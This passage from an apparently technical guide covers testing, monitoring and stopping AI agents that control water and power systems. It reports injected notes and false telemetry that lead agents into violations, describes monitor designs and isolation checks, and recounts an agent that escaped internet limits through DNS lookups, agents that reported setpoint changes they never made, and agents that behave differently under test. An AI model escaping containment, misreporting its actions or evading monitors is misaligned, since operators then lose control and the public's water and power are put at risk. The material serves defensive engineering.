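This habit weakened in runs where the request came with a note from the company managing the solar units, which said that verification was not required. The table shows how many unsafe requests ended in a violation.

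| | False telemetry | False telemetry and the note | Wrong phase | Wrong phase, with the gate's rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 2 of 29 | 4 of 23 | 1 of 23 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 1 of 29 | 1 of 23 | 4 of 23 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 23 | 2 of 23 |
| Script that trusts the estimate | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 | 13 of 23 | – |

Haiku approved its two requests without reading a meter. Sonnet read 12 meters, all at the units making the request rather than where the model predicted the largest rise. Putting the gate's rules in the prompt had no clear effect on phase errors. A script that followed those rules exactly also let 6 of the 23 requests through, because rules short enough for a prompt are cruder than the gate's statistical tests.

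Xia applied the independent-evidence gate to the agents' decisions. The gate blocked every violation that followed the note and all but one of those caused by a wrong phase. Across the three models, it removed seven violations in total and added none, but the numbers for any single model are too small to support a conclusion. All three models came from one developer, and the attackers did not adapt to the agents' checks.

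In a further experiment, Haiku and Sonnet had the gate as a tool. In one version, using it was optional. In the other, the grid carried out only the exact settings the gate had approved. The table gives the violations among 164 unsafe requests.

| | Check optional | Check mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 11 | 14 |
| Script that never uses the check | 72 | 0 |

Making the check mandatory did not reduce the models' violations, and the small increases could be due to chance. When the check was optional, Haiku had already used it in 93 percent of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Nearly all the violations were requests that the check had wrongly approved, mostly because of phase errors. Requiring a check does not correct its errors, so better evidence would have helped these agents more than a stricter procedure.

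Enforcement protects against agents like the script in the last row. The mandatory check stopped all 72 of the script's violations, though it also blocked its safe requests because the script never asked for approval. A utility cannot know that its agent will always behave as Haiku and Sonnet did here, since an injected note might be more persuasive or a model update might change the agent's behavior. Careful agents lost only 2 to 5 percentage points of the safe export under the requirement, a difference that could be chance. The gate should therefore sit outside the agent, choose its own meters and run the partial command itself. In the first experiment, the agents' own trial steps briefly pushed the voltage over the limit in 7 of 1,027 cases.

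### Learned controllers and trusted sensors

Controllers that do not use language have the same weakness. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained a reinforcement-learning controller on the same 123-point grid. False voltage readings raised its violations from 650 to 5,437 over 50 simulated days, while a version trained on such attacks had no violations. However, the attacker could change readings by up to 10 percent of nominal voltage. In Xia's attack, the largest change to a reading was typically about 0.5 percent. The study also included no bad-data tests, so it does not show that training protects against attacks designed to go unnoticed.

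In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) asks how many false measurements a safety monitor can tolerate. A learned controller shifts load between cells in a mobile phone network, and the monitor switches to a simple fallback when a cell nears overload. Many of the monitor's measurements come from customers' handsets, which an attacker can own.

The main theorem assumes measurements without random noise and a monitor that never interrupts the controller while the network is well within its limits. Such a monitor can guarantee safety against q false measurement channels only if the remaining channels still determine the network's state after any 2q are removed. With identical sensors, tolerating one false sensor requires three, because when only two disagree, nobody can tell from the readings alone which is wrong.

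A monitor can tolerate far more false channels when it knows which sensors the attacker cannot reach. In Al-Eryani's simulated ring of six cells with six handset-based channels, a monitor with two trusted counters inside the base stations could tolerate one false channel. With three trusted counters, it could tolerate all six being false, because the counters alone were enough to determine the state. The paper is by a single author at a company and contains only theory and simulation, and the three-counter requirement applies only to that layout. Al-Eryani also shows that a monitor that reads only the agents' messages can tolerate no false channels, since an attacker may control everything it reads.

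If the operator has too few trusted sensors, the monitor can assume the worst state that fits the readings. At the water utility, the gate would use the lower of two level readings to decide whether the pumps may stay off, and the higher to decide whether they may run. An attacker who falsified one sensor could not get a dangerous schedule approved, but could make the gate reject nearly everything the agent proposed. The pumps would then run on the PLC's own schedule, which needs a level signal that the attacker cannot reach.

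## Testing the design before it goes live

The water utility's design is meant to limit the agent to six tags, check each value at a command gate and leave a PLC able to run the pumps on its own. The utility still has to show that the design works. Testing should begin where a failure can't cause harm and move towards the real pumps one stage at a time.

| Stage | What a pass shows | What stops the release |
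|---|---|---|
| 1. Each boundary alone | The firewall, gateway and gate enforce their rules whatever the agent sends | A forbidden command gets through, or normal commands do not |
| 2. Agent in simulation | The agent does its task, and the tested attacks cause no simulated harm | Simulated harm, or a result no better than the present schedule |
| 3. Hardware in the loop | Real PLCs respond as the simulation assumed | A PLC keeps a bad value, or the pumps stop when the agent is cut off |
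| 4. Live data, no write access | The agent copes with real readings, gaps and notes | A proposal that would have broken a limit |
| 5. Limited writes | The whole chain works on real equipment under supervision | An unexplained mismatch between the command, the read-back value and the plant's response |

For IT, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend testing agents in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), then deploying them in phases. They also recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that staff can return to one known to work.

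### Testing the boundaries without a model

In the first stage, a script takes the agent's place and uses the agent's credentials on a copy of the control system. It tries to write to each of the 1,194 forbidden tags and presents expired tokens and tokens for the wrong task. It also sends values to the gate that are just inside, exactly on and just outside every limit. Because the script can try every forbidden tag, this test needs no statistics.

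Zhou and colleagues tested their gates directly as well as with agents. They took simulated grid states in which some lines were overloaded and some voltages were out of range, listed all 42,410 unsafe single actions, and ran each one through every gate. A rule that only forbade new violations admitted 63.2 percent of these actions. Agents under the same rule had recovered the grid in most runs of an easier test with only line overloads, so testing a gate only with agents can fail to reveal that it is weak.

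The script must also send normal commands, such as those from last year's pump schedules, because a gate that refuses everything would pass a test containing only attacks.

### Proving that the test environment is isolated

From the second stage on, a real model runs in the test environment, and staff deliberately try to make it misbehave. The utility therefore has to prove beforehand that nothing the agent does can affect anything outside that environment. During the hacking exercises of 2026, several agents attacked real organisations from environments that their operators thought were contained.

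Lee and colleagues ran their simulated control room in a single container, a closed software environment, with no outbound internet access. Two of their four models ran on the vendors' servers, however, so the calls to those models must have left the site somehow. The utility will have the same exception if it uses a hosted model, and it can check the isolation as follows:

1. **Try to get out.** From the agent's machine and account, a script tries to reach a public website by name and by numeric address, an outside name server, the office network and the live SCADA server. Every attempt should fail.
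2. **Check the script.** Staff open one route on purpose, to a server the utility owns, and run the script again. If that server receives nothing, the script is faulty and the earlier failures prove nothing.
3. **Watch from outside.** A separate device records all traffic at the edge of the test network, because an agent that took over its own machine could alter the records there.
4. **Remove real credentials.** The agent gets test accounts that the live systems reject, and staff search its machine for any other keys.
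5. **Restrict the model connection.** A relay forwards requests to the model provider and nothing else. Staff also switch off any web search or code execution that the provider offers, because these run on the provider's servers, beyond the utility's firewall.
6. **Test the automatic stop.** Any traffic to an unlisted address should end the run at once. The script triggers this before an agent has the chance.

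For tests with real PLCs, someone also has to trace the cables to confirm that the test PLC's outputs lead to the simulator and that it doesn't share a network switch with the live plant.

### What the power-grid benchmarks measure

PowerAgentBench is a pair of public benchmarks for agents that carry out grid studies. The first, *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), tests whether an agent can find the most dangerous double failures in a standard grid with 39 connection points. Any two of the grid's 46 lines and transformers might fail together, which gives 1,035 possible pairs. The agent can run an exact check on only 80 of them before reporting the 20 worst.

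An evaluator that the agent could not access calculated the true severity of all 1,035 pairs. A reported pair earned full credit only if the log showed that the agent had checked it. The table gives averages over eight versions of the grid with different loads and generation.

| Method | Pairs checked | Share of the 20 worst pairs found, checked and reported |
|---|---|---|
| Script that checks the most heavily loaded lines first | 80 | 51.9% |
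| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8.1% |
| Random choice | 80 | 7.9% |
| Command-R | 19 | 1.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28 | 1.3% |

A simple script beat every language model, which is a good reason to include the existing method in any comparison. Command-R found 13.1 percent of the worst pairs but submitted a report in only one of the eight versions. Scoring only the final answers would not have shown whether a model failed to find a danger or found it and failed to report it. None of the language models tried to reduce the overloads, although they had a tool for it.

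Mylonas and colleagues also define a false-safe rate, the share of dangerous cases missing from the part of the report that the agent had checked. This is probably the most useful measure for an operator, but the pilot let the agent report only 20 pairs, while the evaluator counted 52 as dangerous. Even a perfect agent would therefore miss 32, or 62 percent. A utility that adopts the measure should let the agent report every danger it finds. The pilot also used a simplified grid model without voltages.

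*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on studies of how a grid behaves in the seconds after a disturbance. In one task, the agent receives a computer model of a solar plant, and the model fails all eight quality tests. The agent has five attempts to repair it and may change only four controller settings. The benchmark scores compliance separately, so an agent that repairs the model by editing a locked field gets no credit. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten of their runs, and Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine.

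In the other task, the agent ranks short circuits by severity, simulates the worst three and tests remedies. A run counts as a success only if the agent completes every step, stays within its budget and takes only permitted actions. Five commercial models succeeded in 70 to 100 percent of runs, and a small open model succeeded in none.

Both benchmarks measure competence and discipline, not resistance to attack. As Xia points out, PowerAgentBench never corrupts the agent's evidence. The utility can reuse the hidden evaluator and the evidence log but has to add the attacks itself.

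### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A fixed attack set is a recorded list of hostile notes, messages and readings that testers replay unchanged. It is the right tool for comparing two versions of a system because both face the same attacks. Only the attacks with different outcomes help show which version is better. Suppose five notes cause harm only under the old prompt and one causes harm only under the new prompt. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 22 percent of the time, so the utility could not yet claim an improvement.

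A system can score well on fixed attacks and still be insecure. Lee and colleagues generated some of their recorded attacks against one model and warn that the set may be skewed towards that model's weaknesses. An attacker at the utility would adjust each note based on what had worked before. In the simulated control room, the fresh attacks succeeded far more often than the replayed ones.

To be confident in the design, the testers therefore need an adaptive attacker, either a person or a program. The attacker should know the design, including the gate's limits, because the utility cannot count on keeping them secret. Lee and colleagues' simulator has a mode that shows the attacker the full state of the plant and the reason for each refusal, but they have not yet published results from that mode.

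Xia's procedure guards against misleading test results. Xia developed the attacks on existing cases, froze the method, and only then opened a fresh set of cases to measure the success rate. If the utility repairs its gate and retests it only on the notes that exposed the flaw, it learns only that the repair works on those notes. The utility should keep a reserve of attacks that the designers have never seen.

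The score should come from the physical state of the simulated plant: whether the reservoir ran empty or overflowed, whether the chlorine left its safe range, and how often the pumps started. The agent's account should not count, because the agent may refuse in words and still send the command. Lee and colleagues use a language model to judge individual messages, but only to locate the point where an attack began to work.

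The score is more informative if testers record the harmful actions the agent proposes as well as the harm that occurs. If the agent proposed a dangerous dose in 40 of 299 runs and the gate stopped all of them, the score shows no harm, but safety depends entirely on the gate. Running the same days without an attacker also helps, because it gives a baseline for the harm the agent causes by itself.

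The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently when they are being tested. Realistic tag names, notes and timing make a test harder for the agent to recognise. The utility can also replay a day from the live-data stage in the simulator and compare the agent's proposals with those it made on the original day. If they clearly differ, the utility has reason to distrust the simulated results.

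### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an attack really succeeds with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no success in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n test runs produce no failures, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were above the exact bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5 percent. Opus and Sonnet achieved ten successes in ten runs on the solar plant model, which is still compatible with a failure rate of 26 percent. The approximation gives 30 percent, which is a little too high because the sample is so small.

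Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean trials needed to support a claim. The last column shows the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 independent attempts if each attempt succeeds at the claimed rate.

| Claim: attacks succeed less often than | Clean trials needed | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 59 | 99.4% |
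| 1% | 299 | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9.5% |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 4.9% |

To claim that fewer than 1 percent of hostile maintenance notes cause harm, the utility needs to test 299 different notes and find that none causes harm. If it decides in advance to tolerate one harmful note, it needs to test 473. If a note causes harm and the designers fix the flaw, the utility needs to restart the count with new notes, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

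Even after 299 trials without a successful attack, the success rate could still be about 1 percent per note. At that rate, an attacker who can file a hundred notes would probably succeed at least once. This calculation assumes that the attacker learns nothing between attempts.

A better trial is a whole campaign, in which an adaptive attacker may file up to 100 notes and wins if any of them causes harm. If 59 campaigns finish without harm, the utility could claim that fewer than 5 percent of such campaigns succeed. That takes up to 5,900 notes, about as many as the last row of the table, but it also tests an attacker who learns. In Xia's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 7 cents per request. At that rate, 5,900 notes would cost roughly $425, so model fees are unlikely to be the obstacle. Writing good attacks and checking the results would cost far more.

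**Variants of one attack do not count as independent trials.** If testers write ten notes and make 30 versions of each by changing names and pump numbers, they have 300 notes but not much more information than from ten. An agent that resists one version will probably resist the other 29. A common correction for such groups is

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions in each group and ρ is how strongly their outcomes agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ρ at 0.5, the 300 notes are worth 300 / 15.5 ≈ 19 trials, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to about 15 percent. If no attack succeeds, the testers have no data from which to estimate ρ, so the safest choice is to count only the ten distinct attacks.

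Published results need the same caution. The 60 failed attacks on Zhou and colleagues' gate came from four kinds of attack on three grid situations, each repeated five times. The researchers had turned off the model's randomness, so the repeats were probably almost identical. If the attacks are counted as 12 trials instead of 60, the lack of any successes is consistent with an attack success rate of up to 22 percent, rather than up to 5 or 6 percent.

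Xia found no violations in 174 decisions by the Claude models under false telemetry, and gives an upper bound of 2.1 percent for the violation rate. However, those decisions covered only 29 unsafe requests, each given to three models under two versions of the attack. If each request counts as one trial, the bound is about 10 percent.

All these bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test. If none of the testers thought of hiding an instruction in an alarm description, the results don't measure the risk of that attack, however many tests with maintenance notes the agent passed.

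### Real controllers and live data

Hardware-in-the-loop testing, the method used in *PLCBench*, can reveal that a PLC rounds a value, ignores a write during a restart or takes longer to respond than the plant model assumes. Staff should also switch off the agent, the gateway and the identity server one at a time and confirm that the PLC keeps to its own pump schedule.

A real PLC runs in real time, so this stage is too slow for estimating small probabilities. If each trial lasted the 6 hours that the reservoir takes to empty, 299 trials would take 75 days on one test rig. The utility should estimate those probabilities in simulation and use the hardware for the few cases where timing or equipment matters most, including every attack that came close to causing harm.

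In the fourth stage, the agent receives live data, but the gateway denies all its writes. The gate still checks each proposal, and engineers compare the proposal with what the operators did. The agent may encounter a frozen sensor, a missing forecast or a misspelled note for the first time here. However, the readings that follow reflect the operators' decisions rather than the agent's, so engineers cannot learn from this stage how the plant would have responded to the agent or how the agent would have handled that response.

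A quiet period is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. With one plan a day, 90 days without a dangerous proposal would give an upper bound of 3.3 percent on the rate of dangerous plans, and because neighbouring days are so similar, they provide less evidence than 90 independent days would. The period should include a heatwave, a holiday or another event that strains the system. If none occurs, staff can replay past ones.

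The first live writes should be narrow and easy to reverse. The utility might let the agent move only pump 1's start time, by at most 30 minutes, on weekdays when a technician is at the pumps. The utility can add the second pump after a fixed number of weeks without problems, and the chlorine trim last, if at all. After any harm or unexplained change, the utility returns the agent to read-only access until engineers find the cause.

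### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the combination of model, prompt, tools and plant that was tested. Adding one instruction changed the distillation agent's results, and the extra checks in the simulated control room helped only one of two models. An update that looks like an improvement can therefore invalidate an earlier safety result.

The US Department of Energy has built a testbed around this problem. CESER (2026), the department's office for energy security and cybersecurity, released Stormbreaker in July with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It evaluates language models and agents in simulated power systems and OT environments, and it extends Mjölnir, a testbed for AI models in the energy sector that CESER launched in April. Ordinary benchmarks give different models the same fixed set of problems, so they vary only one of the things that affect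 the result. Stormbreaker adds two methods:

- **Configuration transfer** changes one or more parts, such as the prompt, a tool or the environment, and measures the effect in a controlled experiment.
- **Limit discovery** makes a scenario steadily harder until the model fails.

The utility could use the first method to compare its agent before and after adding a new tool. With the second, it could increase the error in the demand forecast step by step and note where the agent first proposes an unsafe schedule. If that happens at an error of 15 percent and real forecasts are often off by 12 percent, the margin is too thin, even if the agent passed every ordinary test. CESER's announcement describes these methods but gives no results, so it is not yet evidence about any particular model.

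The tests a utility needs to repeat depend on what has changed. After a change of model or prompt, it has to repeat the simulations, the attack tests and a period of live observation, but the boundary tests still hold because the gateway's rules are the same. A new tool also requires boundary tests, because it may open another route to the plant. A new pump requires a corrected plant model and new tests of the gate. If the AI model is hosted, the contract should fix the version or require notice of updates, because otherwise the utility may not know that its test results are out of date.

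### What a reviewer should ask for

The reviewer should be someone who did not build the system, and the utility should write down the pass marks before testing begins.

| Claim | Evidence required | Reject if |
|---|---|---|
| The tests cannot affect the outside world | Escape attempts, the check of the script and outside traffic records, all dated before the first agent run | Any unlisted connection, or no proof that the script works |
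| The agent can write to only six tags | Attempts on all 1,194 others, with the agent's credentials | One write succeeds |
| The gate blocks unsafe values and allows normal work | Values around every limit, and a year of past schedules | One unsafe value passes, or refusals of normal schedules exceed the agreed share |
| One false sensor cannot cause harm | Each sensor set falsely high and falsely low in simulation | The reservoir or chlorine leaves its safe range |
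| Fewer than 1% of hostile notes cause harm | 299 distinct notes, scored by the state of the simulated plant | Any harm, or variants counted as separate notes |
| Fewer than 5% of persistent attackers succeed | 59 distinct adaptive campaigns of up to 100 notes each | Any harm, or an attacker who did not know the design |
| The plant runs without the agent | Hardware tests with the agent, gateway and identity server switched off in turn | The pumps stop or leave their own schedule |
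| The results apply to the live system | Matching versions of the model, prompt, tools and gate limits | Any version differs or is missing |

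## Monitoring, stopping the agent and running without it

Testing cannot rule out that the water utility's agent will cause harm once it is live. Staff therefore need to notice when the agent goes wrong, stop it without interrupting the water supply, and run the plant without it for as long as necessary.

### Recording an action from cause to effect

Suppose the agent moves pump 1's start from 05:00 to 04:30, and an engineer later wants to know why. The engineer needs five records, which the software should link with a shared reference number.

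| Record | Example | Where the record is made |
|---|---|---|
| Input and its source | A note about a worn seal on pump 2, filed at 16:10 under a contractor's login | Agent's server |
| Tool call | Set pump 1 to start at 04:30, with the versions of the model and prompt | Agent's server |
| Policy decision | Allowed, with the rule applied and the operator's request | Policy decision point |
| Command | 04:30 written at 21:02 and read back | Gateway and SCADA |
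| Plant's response | Pump 1 starts at 04:30 and the reservoir level rises | Historian |

An intruder on the agent's server could falsify the first two records but not the other three, which come from other machines. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems to check an agent's reports against system logs. In the air-handling trials, such a comparison exposed setpoint changes that agents had reported but never made.

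The agencies also want organisations to log the agent's use of memory, changes to its permissions and its internal reasoning. The logged reasoning may help an engineer find a hostile note, but it is not proof of what caused the agent's action. The agencies warn that such logs become long and repetitive, which makes useful information hard to find. The utility could keep the five linked records for years and the full prompts for only a few months.

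### Learned baselines and written specifications

The April 2026 guide from CISA and its partners distinguishes two ways to detect abnormal behaviour. In baseline-based detection, a statistical model learns what is normal and flags deviations. In specification-based detection, engineers write down the range of valid behaviour and the software flags anything outside it, much as a simple safety system does.

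The guide calls baselines highly effective in OT, where most machines repeat the same few actions, but the learning period has to include every mode of operation. If the utility trained its baseline only in spring, normal activity in the first heatwave might look like an attack.

A baseline is less suitable for an agent, which may act differently on identical prompts. A narrow baseline would flag much of this harmless variation, but widening it would let attacks through. If the agent makes 200 tool calls a day and the baseline wrongly flags 1 percent of them, there are 2 false alarms a day, or 730 a year. If the baseline also catches one real hijacking that year, only 1 alarm in 731 is genuine. In their December 2025 principles, CISA and its partners advise operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones in this way.

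A specification suits the agent better because the agent can vary its behaviour freely within the permitted range. The utility's specification might include these rules:

- Every write under the agent's name in the SCADA log matches a tool call.
- The agent requests only the tags that its current task permits.
- The agent's server contacts only listed addresses and looks up only listed names.

The last rule covers name lookups because an agent can use them to communicate. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no live internet access during a training run in September 2026. The agent found that the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses, still reached the public internet, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI has since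 restricted lookups in that environment to an approved list.

A specification cannot detect a harmful action that its rules permit, or one that nobody considered when writing it. The UK AI Security Institute discovered its agents' attacks on outsiders because security staff noticed unusual outgoing data, which is closer to baseline detection than to checking against a specification. The utility could therefore use both methods, automatically blocking the agent's writes when it breaches the specification and only alerting a person when it deviates from the baseline.

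Baselines also work well for the machines around the agent. The guide suggests monitoring the intervals between messages, because an impostor sending commands in the gateway's name would make the gateway appear to send messages too often.

The guides give no detection rates for either method. The closest measurement is from a test of AEGIS, the monitor for agents on supercomputers, but the test included only 12 attack runs and did not involve a plant.

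### Who may stop the agent

A fast alarm helps little if nobody knows who should act on it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a rule that OpenAI applied to its advanced models in August 2026. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests a serious breach, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

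The response to the DNS incident a month later was slower. The training run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have been stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) calls this a failure of the kill switch.

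Even a one-hour delay would be too long for a chlorine overdose at the utility, because the water reaches the first homes in 30 minutes. If the pumps were off, the reservoir would run empty three hours after the low-level alarm. A technician needs 90 minutes to reach the pumps, so a delay of two and a half hours would leave too little time.

CISA and its partners want the response plan to specify when to disconnect each system and who has the authority to do it. The utility should let any operator on duty block the agent's writes without asking permission. A false alarm would make pumping slightly more expensive for a few hours.

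### The stopping procedure

The official guides recommend most of the following steps but do not combine them into one sequence for an agent. At the utility, the order would be:

1. **Block writes.** The operator sets the gateway to refuse every write from the agent. This takes seconds and needs no diagnosis.
2. **Hand over to fallback control**, the conventional or manual control that runs the process without the agent. The PLC discards the agent's schedule and chlorine trim, which would otherwise stay in force after step 1. The operator then checks the reservoir level on an independent gauge.
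3. **Revoke credentials.** Staff remove the agent's key from the register, cancel its tokens, and disable its office account and its keys for outside services.
4. **Isolate the host.** Staff disconnect the agent's server from the network but leave it switched on, because its working memory may contain the only trace of an intruder.
5. **Preserve records.** Staff copy the server's memory, the logs, the prompts and the agent's stored notes. They also ask the model provider for its records promptly, since a provider may keep them only for a limited time.
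6. **Verify setpoints and controller logic.** Engineers compare them with a trusted backup.
7. **Decide on return.** The plant manager decides whether the agent may come back, and with what access.

The first two steps protect the water supply, so they should not wait for the investigation.

Step 6 is necessary even if the reservoir level looks normal, because an intruder may have left a change that takes effect later. For example, a false startup value might do nothing until the PLC restarts after several months. CISA and its partners recommend backing up each controller's logic, its list of inputs and outputs, and its startup values. Engineering software can compare a backup with the program running on the PLC, and the guide advises keeping a licensed copy of the software on site.

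A backup made after the intrusion could contain the intruder's changes. The guide recommends a full backup immediately before and after every configuration change, which would give the utility dated backups to choose from.

For step 7, the utility needs to know why the incident happened. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), which applies the ideas behind STPA to past incidents. If a false note led to a high chlorine dose, the utility would also investigate why the agent could read the note while it had permission to change the dose, and why the gate allowed that value.

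Restoring an earlier version of the agent helps if an update caused the fault, but not if the cause was a stolen key or a false maintenance record. Once engineers have fixed the cause and repeated the relevant tests, they should restart the agent with read-only access at first.

### Cutting the agent off partway through a task

Suppose the agent plans to run pump 1 from 21:00 to 01:00. It writes the start time, but the operator blocks the agent before it can write the stop time. The pump delivers 450 cubic metres an hour and the town uses 200 at night, so the reservoir gains 250 an hour. If the reservoir starts with 3,000 cubic metres, its remaining capacity of 2,000 would fill in 8 hours, by 05:00. Only the float switch would then prevent an overflow.

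The utility can prevent this in several ways:

- **Complete schedules.** The gate accepts a start time only together with a stop time, so half a schedule never reaches the PLC.
- **A timeout.** The agent's sixth tag is a counter that should change every minute. If it stops for ten minutes, the PLC switches to its own schedule. Blocking the agent's writes also stops the counter, so the handover happens even if the operator forgets step 2.
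- **Safe default values.** The pumps return to the PLC's schedule, and the chlorine returns to the dose set by the conventional controller.

With both pumps off, the present demand of 500 cubic metres per hour would draw about 83 cubic metres from the reservoir in ten minutes, less than 2 percent of its capacity. A much shorter timeout would cause a handover at every brief network fault. The timeout does not protect against a hijacked agent, which can keep the counter running.

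Switching everything off would be an unsafe default, because the town needs both water and disinfection. The handover also has to respect the pumps' minimum running time of 30 minutes.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend fail-safe defaults and "graceful degradation", in which a system keeps working in part when some functions fail. In their December 2025 principles, CISA and its partners want plants to update their existing safety and incident procedures to cover the AI's new failure states and ways to bypass or replace it. The guides give no timeouts or default values, so engineers have to calculate them for each process.

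### Containing an intrusion while the water keeps running

In some cases staff may have to stop more than the agent. The April 2026 guide gives two contrasting examples. If an intruder has reached the safety network, shutting down the plant may limit the damage to a financial loss. If staff find an intruder only on a disconnected engineering workstation, the plant may be able to continue. Because a town cannot go without water for long, the utility should plan for each part of the system separately:

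| What staff find | What they stop | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaches its specification | The agent's writes | Pumps and dosing under conventional control |
| An intruder is in the office network | Connections between the office and the plant | The plant, without forecasts or new work orders |
| A PLC's program differs from the backup | That PLC | Pumps, by hand from the switches beside them |
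| Someone has altered the chlorine cut-off | The main dosing pump | The standby pump, at its fixed low dose |

The guide warns that isolating a control network can itself disrupt the process. It recommends that security staff and operators work out which functions can continue in isolation and for how long. For example, the utility might find that it orders chlorine through the office network, so dosing could continue only until the stock ran out.

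As a milder first step, the guide suggests "soft segmentation", a carefully defined dividing point within the network. At the utility, staff could block all writes at the gateway but let data keep flowing one way out of the plant, so that engineers elsewhere could still monitor it.

### When the supplier withdraws the model

A supplier can also stop the agent without warning. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers as a result. Its other models remained available.

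According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, and planned to restore access through outside cloud platforms as soon as possible.

This suspension affected customers, but probably not cautious utilities, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days earlier and nobody could have properly tested it for use in a plant by then. The case is still a warning to utilities because a similar order could apply to an older model. Utilities outside the United States may be at greater risk, since a supplier that could verify nationality might cut off only its foreign customers.

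Fable 5 also returned with a new filter for requests related to hacking. Anthropic says the filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and that blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An agent that drafts PLC code could receive some answers from a model the utility has never tested. The utility should repeat its tests whenever a model is restored.

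After the DNS incident, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, so such a pause would stop any agent that depended on the model. The case shows that a supplier may halt tool use for safety reasons, but it is not evidence of a customer outage. TechSpot identifies the model in the incident as an internal research model, and Business Standard describes a pause in OpenAI's own work without mentioning any customer who lost service.

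Routine retirements affect every customer still using the model, though normally with notice. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and requests to a retired model fail. Sixty days would be too short for a utility that wants to observe a replacement in live use for 90 days before trusting it, so the utility should start testing the next model before the notice arrives.

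The utility could keep a second, fully tested model in reserve. In June, another Anthropic model would have been enough, but if all of Anthropic's services failed, the utility would need a model from another provider or one running on site. The gateway should block writes from any untested model, so that the agent's software cannot switch to one unnoticed.

The simplest fallback for pump scheduling is the PLC's own schedule. Nineteen days without the agent would then raise electricity bills but not interrupt the water supply. An agent is a much greater risk if neither staff nor conventional control can take over its work, and the utility should not let an essential service depend on such an agent.

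### Keeping the skill to run the plant by hand

Fallback control may also need people who can start a pump, judge a chlorine dose and recognise a false reading. Staff who rely on AI can lose these skills. In their December 2025 principles, CISA and its partners therefore recommend training operators to check the AI's output by other means, including their own senses and separate vibration, temperature or voltage readings. At the utility, an operator could read the gauge at the reservoir, listen to the pumps and measure the chlorine with a hand-held kit.

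The April 2026 guide recommends reviewing the incident plan at least every quarter and testing it at least once a year. One test a year may not give operators enough practice. If the utility has five shift crews and only one takes part in each annual test, each crew practises once every five years. Drilling every crew each quarter would mean 20 drills a year.

Some drills should begin without warning while the agent is partway through a schedule, with a supervisor ready to intervene. Others should last several days, because a long outage may include a pump repair or a change in the weather that a one-hour exercise would miss. The utility should record how long each crew takes to block the agent's writes and bring the pumps under stable control, and whether the water level and chlorine stay within limits.

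The guides do not measure how quickly operators lose these skills or how much practice prevents the loss, so the utility's own drill results would be its most useful evidence. If crews take longer in October's drill than they did in January's, the utility should schedule regular days without the agent.
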